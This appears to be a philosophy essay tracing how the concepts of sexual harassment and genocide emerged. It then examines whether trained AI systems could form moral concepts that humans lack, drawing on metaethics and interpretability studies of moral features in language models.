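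A new thick concept changes what people notice. Suppose a supervisor keeps touching an employee who has asked him to stop. People without the concept of sexual harassment may notice mainly that he is a pest, or that she is upset. People with the concept also notice that he controls her pay and that she will find it hard to complain. They group his behaviour with a colleague's constant sexual remarks, which might otherwise look like bad jokes, and a manager's offer of promotion in return for sex, which might otherwise look like a bribe. The employee can also hold her employer responsible, whereas before she could only resent the man or leave.

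People's feelings can change too. Rorty (1990), in *Feminism and Pragmatism*, starts from John Rawls's picture of moral reasoning, in which people adjust their general principles and their reactions to particular cases until the two agree. Principles of equal rights had done little to change those reactions. On Rorty's reading, feminists were trying to change them directly, partly through new language, so that people would feel rage at what they had been resigned to.

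### Sexual harassment

Carmita Wood, a mother of four, worked as an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. She resigned after the strain of fending off the professor's sexual advances made her physically ill. According to *Time*, Cornell had refused her a transfer and then denied her unemployment benefits because she had left for "personal reasons". Early in 1975 she asked for help from a university programme where Lin Farley taught a course on women and work.

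Farley had already come across the problem, as Baker (2005) describes in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*. There was little to read about women and work, so the students talked about their own jobs. Farley realised that every woman in the room had at some time quit or lost a job because of how men at work behaved. Farley's colleague Karen Sauvigné later recalled that none of them had ever told anyone.

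These women already knew what had happened to them, that they hated it and how it had harmed them. They didn't know how common it was, and they had no name that would let them treat it as one kind of wrong. Erin Blakemore, writing for History.com, reports that the group considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". The choice affected which cases would be grouped together. "Coercion" suggests a threat, and the women wanted a phrase that also covered subtle, persistent behaviour. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), a press release of 3 April, put the phrase into print. A month later 275 women came to a public meeting in Ithaca, where about twenty testified. The transcript, *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), includes testimony from three waitresses, a factory shop steward and an assistant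 professor.

Other women had gone to court before anyone coined the term. They relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race and sex discrimination in employment. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal trial courts issued written opinions on such claims, and five rejected them. The judges in those five cases saw a personal, isolated problem unrelated to the woman's sex or her job. This is much what McDowell would expect of people who don't share the concern behind a concept. Three of the five defeats came after the Ithaca press release, so having a name for the problem was not enough to persuade those judges.

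A comparison with race helped more. Three of the six plaintiffs, Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller, were African American, and Barnes and Williams worked at federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. Baker argues that their experience of racism helped them recognise sexual demands at work as discrimination. They could also point to earlier rulings that racial harassment broke the same law.

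Employers called the behaviour bad manners, newspaper editorials mocked the one early victory, and many activists in women's organisations at first thought the issue unimportant. But in 1977 appeal courts began to reverse the defeats. Baker partly credits speak-outs and press coverage. Judges could also accept the claim under an existing law, which must have helped.

Women in coal mines and on building sites then pressed for the concept of sexual harassment to include a hostile working environment. Men in these jobs often wanted women to leave, rather than to have sex with them. One Kentucky miner's male colleagues stripped her and covered her in grease, and no one had offered her anything in exchange for sex. Federal guidelines adopted the broader definition, and the Supreme Court accepted it in 1986. The activists disagreed about the cause of harassment. Farley blamed men's need to control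 women's labour, while members of a group in Massachusetts also blamed capitalism and racism. People could evidently share the concept without agreeing on why harassment happens.

### Genocide

The lawyer Raphael Lemkin named genocide in 1944, but the practice was ancient, and people had condemned it before. *Genocide in International Law* (Schabas, 2000) describes how France, Britain and Russia responded to the massacres of Armenians in 1915 by announcing that they would hold Ottoman officials personally responsible for crimes "against humanity and civilization". In 1919 a commission of the victorious powers listed attempts to "denationalize" occupied peoples, including the beating of Serbs for saying "good morning" in Serbian.

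American delegates objected to the commission's phrase "laws of humanity". They argued that such laws vary from person to person and so have no place in a criminal court. President Woodrow Wilson also objected that creating a new category of crime would mean punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. Both objections concern law more than morality, so someone could accept them and still think the massacres abominable.

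Lemkin (1944), in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, defined genocide as the destruction of a nation or ethnic group. It could be a coordinated plan of many different actions against the foundations of a group's life, and did not have to be immediate or consist only of killing. Lemkin gives the example of an occupier who confiscates the property of people who have fled. If the occupier takes the property only because the owners are Poles, Jews or Czechs, the confiscations weaken those groups, even though they may look like violations of individual owners' rights alone.

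Much of the chapter lists German occupation measures. In Poland, a savings bank repaid only depositors who could prove German origin. Polish couples in the annexed areas needed a governor's permission to marry, which he refused on principle. In Warsaw, Jews received 20 per cent of their pre-war rations, compared with 93 per cent for Germans. The occupiers kept alcohol cheap while food prices soared. These had seemed to be separate matters of banking, marriage law, rationing and price control. Lemkin's concept groups them with mass murder as parts of one attempt to destroy nations.

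Existing words didn't cover this. "Germanization" implied that the Poles would survive and become German, when the Germans were killing or removing many of them. "Denationalization" left out physical destruction and the imposition of the occupier's way of life, and some writers used it to mean only the loss of citizenship. The Hague Regulations, the main rules for occupying armies, also had gaps. They banned many of the acts on Lemkin's list, but not, for example, paying subsidies for children whom German soldiers fathered with local women.

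Schabas remarks that few new words have succeeded as quickly as "genocide". Prosecutors at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders were using it within about a year, although the judges left it out of their verdict. The judges also counted persecution as a crime against humanity only if it happened after the war began. Schabas explains in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* that this restriction prompted Cuba, Panama and India to take the matter to the United Nations. In December 1948, the UN adopted a convention against genocide with the support of all 56 states that voted.

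States accepted a much narrower concept of genocide than Lemkin's. An expert draft had covered physical, biological and cultural genocide. The drafting committee removed cultural genocide, except for the forcible transfer of children to another group, and voted against adding measures that drive people from their homes to the definition. It also rejected a rule Lemkin had wanted, which would have let any country try offenders wherever they had committed the crime. The third edition of Schabas's *Genocide in International Law* attributes the narrow definition to the heavy duties that states take on to prevent and punish the crime. Moses's *The Holocaust, Genocide, and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem* puts more weight on politics. It argues that Lemkin made the concept broad to cover both Jewish and non-Jewish victims of the Nazis, and that the convention then redefined it to resemble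 the Holocaust more closely.

Most people now use "genocide" for a wide range of mass atrocities, a usage that fits neither Lemkin's definition nor the convention's. The unanimous vote in 1948 therefore shows agreement on a word and a legal text, but it doesn't show that everyone had acquired the same concept.

### Who lacked the concept?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's story well known in her field with *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where it is the main example of a hermeneutical gap, a shared lack of concepts that keeps people from making sense of an experience. Fricker argues that people understand their lives partly through their society's shared concepts. Powerful groups have more influence over which concepts develop because they dominate the professions where people work out public meanings, such as law, politics and journalism. Less powerful groups are therefore more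 likely to have experiences for which there is no shared concept.

The gap also harms people unequally. Neither Wood nor the professor had the concept of sexual harassment, but he had no need of it, and its absence may have protected him. Wood needed it to explain why she had left. Fricker compares such cases with that of a patient whose illness doctors have not yet identified. The patient is unlucky, but Wood suffered an injustice, because the gap arose from women having less say than men in shaping shared meanings.

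Critics object that this underrates what the victims understood. Linh Mac, who cites Rebecca Mason and José Medina for this criticism, points out in the Syndicate discussion that women could already speak of "unwanted kisses". That description was correct, but it conveyed how one woman felt about one man's behaviour, while "sexual harassment" named something done to her, whatever she felt. The lawsuits support the critics, since Barnes had claimed sex discrimination before the Ithaca women had their term. In cases like hers, the judges and employers were the ones who failed to understand.

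Still, the critics' point doesn't apply equally to everyone. Sauvigné said it was a revelation when the Ithaca women compared their stories, which would be odd if they had already understood everything. Some women probably had the concept in 1974, while others had only a strong sense that something was wrong.

A moral concept can therefore be missing from human vocabulary in very different ways. In 1974 the term was missing from public life, and most judges would not have grouped the cases together. But anyone could have described a single incident in ordinary English, and a few plaintiffs already saw what the incidents had in common. The history of the concept of genocide is similar. In 1933 Lemkin proposed two new crimes to a conference in Madrid. "Barbarity" meant attacks on people as members of a group, and "vandalism" meant the destruction of a group's art and culture. The conference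 did not adopt the proposal, but Lemkin later said that it amounted to the concept of genocide. If so, the concept is eleven years older than the word.

A person's difficulty in finding words is also weak evidence that humanity lacks a concept. Mac observes that people can feel stuck when a suitable word exists but they can't think of it, as well as when nobody has coined one. To establish that humanity lacked a moral concept, a researcher would have to ask the people the concept concerned, including those whose views seldom reached courts or books.

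### Did the concepts reveal a wrong or help to make it?

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) argues that moral progress in belief comes from a deeper grasp of concepts people already have. She holds that nobody could understand or pass on a moral insight that required a totally new concept. On her account, past societies did wrong because they refused to examine their own practices, not because they lacked some new moral idea.

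Both histories support the first part of this, since the women who sued relied on the idea of discrimination, and Lemkin compared the destruction of a nation to murder on a vastly greater scale. But a concept can build on familiar ones and still be new. Someone might understand discrimination in general without knowing how supervisors use sexual demands or why victims keep quiet. Learning about harassment also changed what judges took discrimination to include.

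Histories of successful concepts also can't show that nobody ever formed a concept unconnected to existing ideas, because such a concept would have won few followers and left few records. The refusal to look may describe some of the judges, who had the evidence in front of them, but it doesn't explain well why the women in Farley's class had kept their experiences to themselves.

Rorty rejects the assumption that existing language can state every important moral truth. One of his examples comes from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. A court allowed women to be excluded from jobs as prison guards because inmates might rape them, and it treated that danger as if nobody could change it. Rorty thinks argument fails in such cases because the premises reformers need sound crazy in the only language available. In his view, people first have to start using words in new ways, and the new usage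 causes beliefs to change without giving anyone a reason to change them.

Rorty therefore thinks feminists should stop claiming to see moral reality more accurately than their opponents, and instead compare present practices with a better future that they can so far only dimly imagine. He admits that this has a drawback. Moral realists, who think moral judgments can be true whatever anyone believes, can say that women were always entitled to what they now demand. Rorty has to say that past oppression was wrong mainly because of the possibilities it suppressed, rather than because it was unjust to women as they then were.

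This is hard to accept in Wood's case, since the professor's behaviour made her ill before anyone had named it. Rorty can acknowledge her suffering, because he counts the capacity to suffer among the few human features that don't depend on history. But he can't say that some fact independent of human practices made the behaviour unjust. He does have a good explanation of why five courts heard such facts and didn't recognise them as discrimination.

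Congdon takes a middle position. He compares calling the sea tempestuous, which does not change the sea, with calling one's own emotions tempestuous, which may change them. He uses "articulation" for the second kind of statement, which tries to describe something faithfully but also changes it. On this view, the humiliation and anger of harassed women were real before 1975 and justified criticism of the men. The concept of sexual harassment then changed how people worked and what they expected of one another. Kristina Gehrman, another contributor to the Syndicate discussion, adds that new concepts make new actions possible. For instance, no employer could ignore a harassment complaint before such complaints existed.

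So people can discover one wrong and, by naming it, create the conditions for another. Congdon goes further, holding that morality depends on what human beings need in order to flourish and that new concepts can change those needs too. Mark Hopwood objects that if our idea of being human can change, we need some independent idea of the good to judge whether it has changed for the better. Congdon replies that the only fixed point is the formal claim that whatever is good is good for some kind of creature, and that people have to work out what kind they are. This avoids a fixed list of human needs, but it gives no way to choose between two accounts of what kind of creature people are.

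Gehrman gives same-sex marriage as an example of how hard the choice can be. Some critics regard marriage as a patriarchal institution and fear that extending it to gay couples extends its harm. Nobody could find out whether the critics were right until the couples had married, when it was too late to undo the change. Congdon accepts that a new concept can distort what is good, and that people may then reshape their lives to fit the distortion.

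The popularity of a new moral description doesn't protect against this. Rorty notes that under the Nazis it did not sound crazy to describe the extermination of minorities as a moral purification of Europe. He lists the Nazis with the early Christians and early socialists as movements that used new language to bring about possibilities nobody had imagined. A realist would say the Nazis' description was false, and Congdon could appeal to the suffering it concealed, but Rorty can condemn it only from the standpoint of a different community.

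## Could a trained system form a moral concept that humans lack?

The women in Farley's class reached a new moral concept by comparing experiences that nobody had put side by side before. Trained systems can compare far more cases than any class, and some of them have found useful groupings that people had missed. This suggests an argument by analogy:

1. Trained systems form useful groupings that people lack.
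2. Whether an act is cruel, unfair or wrong depends on patterns in the situation.
3. Existing moral concepts miss some of these patterns.
4. A system that learns from enough descriptions of what people do could come to represent one of the missing patterns.

If all four are true, a trained system could form a moral concept that humans lack.

History supports the claim that existing concepts miss something. In 1970 few people would have grouped a supervisor's sexual demands with a colleague's constant remarks, as the concept of sexual harassment now does, and it is unlikely that the last missing moral concept was found in the twentieth century. Trained systems have found useful groupings that nobody had drawn before, such as the DNA fragment lengths behind the Alzheimer's diagnoses, but it is doubtful that they have found concepts nobody had, since neither the chess study nor the biological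 work has confirmed one.

### How new is a new moral concept?

Suppose a system trained on a large archive of complaints has a single feature for three kinds of case. A company makes customers call four times to cancel a contract. A man asks his sister for money every day until she gives in. A public office uses forms so long that people abandon claims they are entitled to. In each case, someone gets their way by using up another person's patience, a pattern we can call attrition.

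Attrition might just be a finer distinction within the concept of consent, which everyone already agrees matters. The system has separated people who agree because they are persuaded from people who agree because they are tired. Attrition might instead be a new grouping of familiar wrongs. People already resented all three kinds of case, but thought of them as bad service, family trouble and bureaucracy. Lemkin's concept of genocide similarly grouped far more serious wrongs that had looked like separate matters of banking, marriage and rationing.

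People who acquired a new thick concept would also condemn conduct that hardly anyone had minded before, because they would now share the concern behind the concept. Someone who had attrition as a thick concept might object to a charity that sends nine polite reminders. A new thin concept would not describe a particular kind of conduct. It would be a rival to "wrong" or "ought", and someone could use it to decide what to do in any situation. None of the historical cases was of this kind, and it is hard to say what an example would look like.

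The analogy with chess works best for finer distinctions and new groupings. Most of the concepts the AlphaZero researchers found looked like new combinations of familiar ideas, and attrition is also easy to explain once someone has noticed it. Nothing in chess corresponds to a new thin concept, because AlphaZero's goal of winning was fixed.

### Could an outsider find the pattern?

Moral verdicts depend on other facts. If it is wrong to break one promise and right to break another, something else about the two cases must differ. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, and nearly all of them accept it. It seems to follow that a system good enough at finding patterns could work out what wrong acts have in common.

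John McDowell argued in 1981 that this doesn't follow. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes the passage and examines the debate that followed. Suppose someone has a long list of cruel acts, each described without moral words. Supervenience guarantees that any act exactly like one on the list, in the same circumstances, is also cruel. It doesn't guarantee that the listed acts share anything besides cruelty that other acts lack. If they don't, someone who sees only the non-moral descriptions has no basis for judging the next case. To see why those acts belong together, that person would have to understand cruelty, which for McDowell means taking part in the practice of caring about it. Simon Blackburn named the idea shapelessness, because a moral concept would then have no shape that anyone could see from outside that practice.

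McDowell's defenders note that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a spinal tap is not, even though it also hurts. In another of their examples, refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder after all. Such complications could continue indefinitely.

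If McDowell is right, a system with no moral concerns could not learn "cruel" from non-moral descriptions, and people could not recognise an unfamiliar moral concept from a list of its instances. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks a thick concept's description and evaluation are inseparable must accept shapelessness. If shapelessness were false, an outsider could track the non-moral pattern and mimic the concept's users without sharing their evaluation.

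Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that without a pattern nobody could learn a moral concept. Their target was particularism, the view that no true general principles connect moral verdicts with non-moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* lists McDowell as a prominent contemporary particularist inspired by Aristotle, though he tends not to use the label.

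Tsu (2012) sets out their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People meet only a limited number of examples of cruelty, yet they can judge new cases. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common and that learners have picked it up. What they have in common needn't be a single feature. Suppose that some cruel acts cause pain for amusement, some expose a person to ridicule, and some leave a dependent person without help. No feature appears in all of them, but each has at least one of the three, which is still a pattern.

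Tsu defends shapelessness against this reply and doubts that it explains learning. If the pattern is enormously complex, it is unclear how people with limited minds could learn it. If it is simple, it is odd that nobody has managed to state it, even for an ordinary concept such as "game". Tsu also appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, according to which people judge a new case by how closely it resembles typical examples, so they may not need a feature that all cases share.

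Neural networks weaken both objections. A network can learn from examples to tell horses from other animals even though no one could write down the pattern it uses, so a limited learner can pick up a pattern too complex to state. And if a learner judges resemblance by non-moral features, resembling one set of examples more than another is a non-moral pattern, however untidy. This answers the objection that no learner could have found a non-moral pattern in cruelty, though it doesn't prove that cruelty has one.

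Väyrynen argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not special to morality. Philosophers have had notorious trouble analysing even "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and the same seems true of "painful". So the lack of a definition is no more of a barrier to learning "cruel" than to learning "horse". McDowell claimed only that moral concepts may be shapeless. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen found anyone openly defending was that they are shapeless for all we know, and Väyrynen replies that for all we know they are not. A pattern too complicated for human language or thought would still count as a shape, and a machine might find such a pattern where people might miss it.

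A system that judged new cases well would seem to count against McDowell only if it were an outsider, with no moral vocabulary to draw on. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi, a language model taught moral judgment, generalised strongly to unfamiliar situations. But Delphi already had that vocabulary, because language models learn from text in which people constantly praise, blame and accuse one another. A fairer test would train a system on descriptions with the moral words removed, teach it "cruel" from a few hundred examples, and check whether it applied the word correctly to new cases.

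McDowell's argument still gives reason to doubt that a system could form a new thick concept. A system could learn existing concepts, and split or combine them, by relying on the concerns expressed in human text. A new thick concept would need a concern that the text doesn't contain, and it is unclear where a system with no concerns of its own would get one.

### The missing win condition

In chess, the result of the game shows which ideas were worth having. Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, and biologists can run an experiment. Sparks points out in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that, for someone trying to win, a good chess move is just one that makes winning more likely. No such formula gives the meaning of "good" in general, because it makes sense to ask of any proposed formula whether following it would be good.

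LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark is a set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The test cases are usually moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Philosophers use these dilemmas to bring out disagreement. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on well-being, would divert the trolley and also push a man off a footbridge to stop it, while a Kantian would refuse to push the man because that treats him as a means to an end. Anyone who scores one of these answers as correct is therefore taking a side in the dispute.

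This argument is about what people can measure, but a system can learn things that nobody can measure. AlphaZero's wins let outsiders check its ideas, but winning also shaped those ideas during training. Outsiders couldn't check a moral concept this way if it had no benchmark, but a system could still form the concept if something in its training rewarded it.

Language models are trained to predict human text and to please human raters. Ratings are an unpromising source of moral concepts that humans lack. Suppose a new concept agrees with the raters in 98 of 100 cases, and in the other two the concept is right and the raters are wrong. A system that copies the raters scores 100 and a system that uses the concept scores 98, so training favours the raters' view. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) saw this kind of dependence when they gave Delphi standard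 questionnaires about morality. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the principles associated with the demographic groups that had labelled its training data.

Developers could give a system a goal other than winning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, which they would learn by watching what people do. Sparks objects that at various times people have collectively preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or gender. A system trained to satisfy those preferences would learn excellent concepts for giving such people what they wanted. Other goals have the same weakness. A system rewarded for reducing suffering might usefully find causes of suffering that nobody had noticed, but its designers would have made the moral choice when they decided what to reward.

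### What predicting text could reward

Prediction is more promising than ratings because people often write about things they don't understand. Before doctors identify a disease, their notes mention its symptoms together. A system that predicts those notes will do better if it represents something like the disease, even though no doctor has named it. OthelloGPT is a small example. It was trained only on lists of moves, but it came to represent the board.

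A model could also form a concept of a wrong that people have not yet named. If a language model were trained only on text written before 1975, that text might include letters, personnel files and court records in which women leave good jobs suddenly, give vague reasons and sometimes mention a particular supervisor. Grouping these stories would help the model predict the next one. It might represent much of what Farley's students worked out, even if the phrase "sexual harassment" never appeared in its training text.

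However, Sauvigné recalled that none of the women in that class had told anyone before. Experiences that people keep to themselves leave little trace in text. A text predictor may therefore have the least data to learn from where there is a hermeneutical gap of the kind Fricker describes.

The nearest evidence comes from a psychology paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, 2019), which used part of the Moral Machine dataset of about forty million decisions on whom a self-driving car should spare. Psychologists often improve a theory by examining its largest prediction errors, but many of those errors are due to chance. If opinion on a dilemma is evenly divided and ten people answer it, they will split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. Agrawal instead compared the theory with the predictions of a machine-learning model, which evens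 out such chance variation by learning from many similar dilemmas.

The comparison showed that the theory improved when it included principles about differences between groups of people, such as age and sex. It also led to three narrower findings, which Agrawal confirmed independently and called criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility. So a predictor can contain regularities in moral judgment that a simpler theory leaves out.

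Psychologists could name all three concepts once they knew where to look, so the concepts were within human reach. They also describe what people decide, which may differ from what people ought to decide. A tendency to dehumanise criminals helps to predict verdicts, but most people who noticed it in themselves would probably want to lose it. Training a system to predict people's judgments can therefore reward it for forming a concept that explains them, even one that people follow without realising it, but not for forming one that would correct them, unless some of the writers have already begun to correct themselves.

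### The ethical resonance hypothesis

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) suggests that suitably designed AI systems, called ethical resonators, could analyse moral material from many cultures and periods and find patterns that people can't see. One part of the system would propose patterns, another would check them for consistency, and the cycle would repeat. Zgliczyński-Cuber calls the results moral meta-patterns, which must appear in different ethical systems, be internally coherent, yield judgments about new cases and stay stable over time.

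The paper contains no experiments, describes no working resonator, and leaves the thresholds for its proposed measures to pilot studies. Much of the evidence it cites addresses other questions. For instance, Aharoni and colleagues found in 2024 that people rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of humans. The raters judged by their own standards, so the result is evidence of skill with human moral concepts and hardly bears on whether a model could find a new one.

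Two of the proposed measures would work against the hypothesis. The first is the proportion of ethical traditions in which a pattern appears. A rule against killing one's neighbours might appear in all of 20 traditions and score 1, whereas the concept of sexual harassment would have scored close to 0 in 1970. The second is how well a pattern predicts people's judgments, which also favours concepts they already follow. A search guided by these scores might discover something that most traditions share and nobody has stated, but it would tend to throw out a concept that people lack.

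Zgliczyński-Cuber recognises that a pattern in moral opinion need not bind anyone, and proposes that a meta-pattern gets its authority from harmonising people's interests in a way that maximises well-being and minimises suffering. People who already accept that goal can, in effect, use it as a win condition for judging patterns, but a Kantian who rejects it has no new reason to follow the patterns.

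The paper names results that would refute the hypothesis. Systems of different designs might consistently find only copies of their data, or the patterns they find might be culturally biased or hopelessly contradictory. But the hypothesis covers only advanced and suitably designed systems, so a defender could blame almost any failure on the design. The hypothesis is therefore better treated as a research proposal. The paper's plans to use randomised data as a control and to compare independent systems are sensible, because similar checks showed that many sparse autoencoder features were artefacts.

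### Knowing what people condemn

Even if a system represents attrition and can pick out new instances as well as any person, the representation might affect its behavior only by helping it predict that people will complain. Similarly, an anthropologist can learn exactly which foods a community forbids and still eat them.

Matti Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) distinguishes a concept's normative role from the property it refers to. As Lau explains, the normative role of a concept such as ought, right or good is the pattern of behaviour and feeling that goes with using it. People who judge that they ought to do something are typically motivated to do it, approve of others who do it, and blame themselves or others for failing to do it. The property that "right" refers to might be maximising utility. A system that only predicts condemnation may roughly track the property that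 a moral concept refers to, but its representation doesn't play the concept's role.

Current language models are a less clear case. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, so whatever represents harm in such a model can affect its actions as well as its predictions. That is part of a normative role, even if the model has no feelings of approval or blame. Sparks would require more, because in Sparks's view someone who makes moral judgments can step back from any goal and ask whether it is good to pursue it. A system that imitates human verdicts doesn't do this, and neither does one that maximises a fixed reward.

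The missing role may not matter much if people can supply it. If a machine picked out attrition and people then began to object to it under that description, humanity would have gained a moral concept, whether or not the machine had one. The machine would be like a statistician whose figures reveal an injustice. This is the most plausible way for the argument by analogy to succeed, because the machine only has to group the cases, and people supply the concern.

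The case is different for a new thin concept, which is Eklund's main subject. Eklund imagines a community whose words for "right" and "ought" play the same roles as ours but pick out different acts. Its members feel bound to do what is "right" in their sense and blame one another for failing. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) presents the difficulty as a choice that a person could face if they knew that they ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, where ought* is the other community's concept, but could not do both.

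A machine could probably acquire a new thin concept of this kind easily. Suppose mistakes in the ratings used to train a model give it a standard of acceptability that guides everything it does but differs from human rightness in one case in fifty. The model arguably already has such a concept. One could also say that it has the ordinary concept and some false beliefs, and Davidson's example of the ketch and the yawl raises the same choice. Either way, few people would call the model's standard a moral discovery.

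### What would have been discovered?

Philosophers who agreed about everything the machine did could still disagree about what it had found, because they disagree about what moral facts are.

A moral realist can say that attrition was wrong before anyone grouped the cases together. A system that identified it would have found something already there, as a biologist finds a species. The system could also be mistaken, however popular its concept became. Eklund calls the ambitious form of this view ardent realism. Drake (2020), reviewing *Choosing Normative Concepts*, says the thought that reality itself values certain ways of valuing and acting motivates it.

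The imagined community is a problem for ardent realists, who want to say that reality favours one community's concept over the other's. If they ask which concept people ought to use, they are already using "ought", and the other community can ask the same question with "ought*" and get its own answer. Eklund argues that ardent realists must therefore hold that a concept's role is enough to fix which acts it picks out, so two concepts with the same role must pick out the same acts. If so, a machine could not have a rival to "ought", because any concept with the same role would mean ought. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that this claim about meaning does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can meet the challenge without it.

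Constructivists think that moral truths are whatever people would accept after reasoning in the right way, for example by adjusting their principles and their reactions to particular cases until the two fit together, as Rawls described. On this view, a machine could propose the concept of attrition, but the concept would become part of morality only if people would accept it after such reasoning. Constructivists would also have to decide whether the machine takes part in the reasoning or only supplies material for it.

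Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval rather than primarily describing facts. On this view, a system that sorts cases but has no attitudes couldn't have a moral concept, though its sorting might lead people to disapprove of something new. Expressivists can still criticise a machine whose standards differ from ours. Blackburn, who defends a view of this kind, says that bad people moralise badly but need not be confused. Similarly, a machine with terrible standards might fully understand the word "wrong".

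There may also be many sets of moral facts. Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, compares ethics with geometry. If two straight lines cross a third, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines must eventually meet on that side in Euclid's geometry but may never meet in hyperbolic geometry. Both geometries work as pure mathematics, so there is no further question about which is true. Clarke-Doane argues that the facts, even the normative ones, similarly do not settle the questions at the centre of our normative lives. Someone could know that an act is right in one sense and wrong in another, and still have to decide whether to do it.

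The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta likewise holds that there are many ethical facts and that it is up to us which to follow. If so, a machine might find ethical facts that nobody had considered and be correct about every one. This would matter much less than it would on a realist view, because knowing the new facts wouldn't commit anyone to acting on them.

Many people will find pluralism hard to accept because it seems to imply that someone who chose to follow facts on which cruelty counts in an act's favour would be making no factual mistake. A pluralist can answer that everyone else would still have good reason, by their own standards, to stop that person. A realist could add that the person was objectively wrong, but that might not move someone who had already chosen cruelty either.

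## How would anyone recognise a new moral concept in a machine?

In 2025 and 2026, several groups looked for moral concepts inside language models or in what the models write. None reported a concept without a human counterpart. Most could not have found one, because they started with existing human categories.

### Starting from human categories

Researchers usually start from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment rests on five basic concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), with liberty added later. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the original five in 14 models. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios involving it and subtracted the average for scenarios that only broke a social norm. They tested the resulting direction on Reddit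 posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, which had learned only to predict text, posts about a concern tended to lie further along its direction than comparison posts, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Even in the model with the clearest separation, a post about the concern ranked above a comparison post only about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

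The models seem to use these directions. When Yu and colleagues added them to the activations at the layer that responded best, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. This happened in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. The researchers then picked the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction at each layer and had GPT-5.1 describe them. Some of the care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Selecting features this way could not pick out one that lay far from all five human concerns.

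The human categories did appear in an unexpected arrangement. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. But in 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was usually separate from everything else. Yu and colleagues suspect that training draws fairness, loyalty and authority together by rewarding compliance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, probed three models from the Allen Institute for AI and most often found sanctity paired with care. Since the findings on sanctity differ, the arrangement may depend on the choice of models or methods.

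Reblitz-Richardson also found something that could be taken for a hidden moral concept. Some dilemmas set two concerns against each other, as when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of 15 such pairings and calculated how much of its direction lay in the plane of the two single-concern directions. The average was 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for planes built from the wrong concerns. The paper interprets the other 88 per cent partly as a representation of moral conflict itself. But much of it may be narrative style, because the dilemmas were short stories and the single-concern examples were plain statements. In the full space the dilemmas formed their own cluster, which disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that the six concerns could account for.

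Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested for this sort of mistake in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, and kept the 227 that five annotators understood as intended. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs differ in prudence, etiquette, taste or the use of evidence. In one of these, someone inspects or forgets a tent before a camping trip. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, and an earlier search had picked out ten in each of 14 models as important for moral verdicts. These heads mattered about as much for the other norms. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.07.

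The sparse autoencoder features did worse. In one dictionary, 91 features that had seemed to respond to moral content had a mean activation of 0.150 on phrases followed by "is morally". When the researchers replaced "morally" with "typically", the mean fell to 0.007. On neutral phrases, such as ones about the weather, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" came at the end. The features were mostly detecting the word "morally", and tests on the new pairs gave the same result in all 14 dictionaries.

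### Searching from the bottom up

A bottom-up search takes groupings from the model first, then compares them with human categories. Reblitz-Richardson tried this by using a clustering program to sort the activations for moral sentences into two to eight groups. The groups hardly matched the six concerns, with a best score of 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Such a poor match could mean that the model has unfamiliar moral categories, or that there are no real clusters to find, and a separate measure showed that the clusters were weak. Reblitz-Richardson names no new moral category. The sentences were also poorly suited to finding one, because each had been written to illustrate one of the six concerns.

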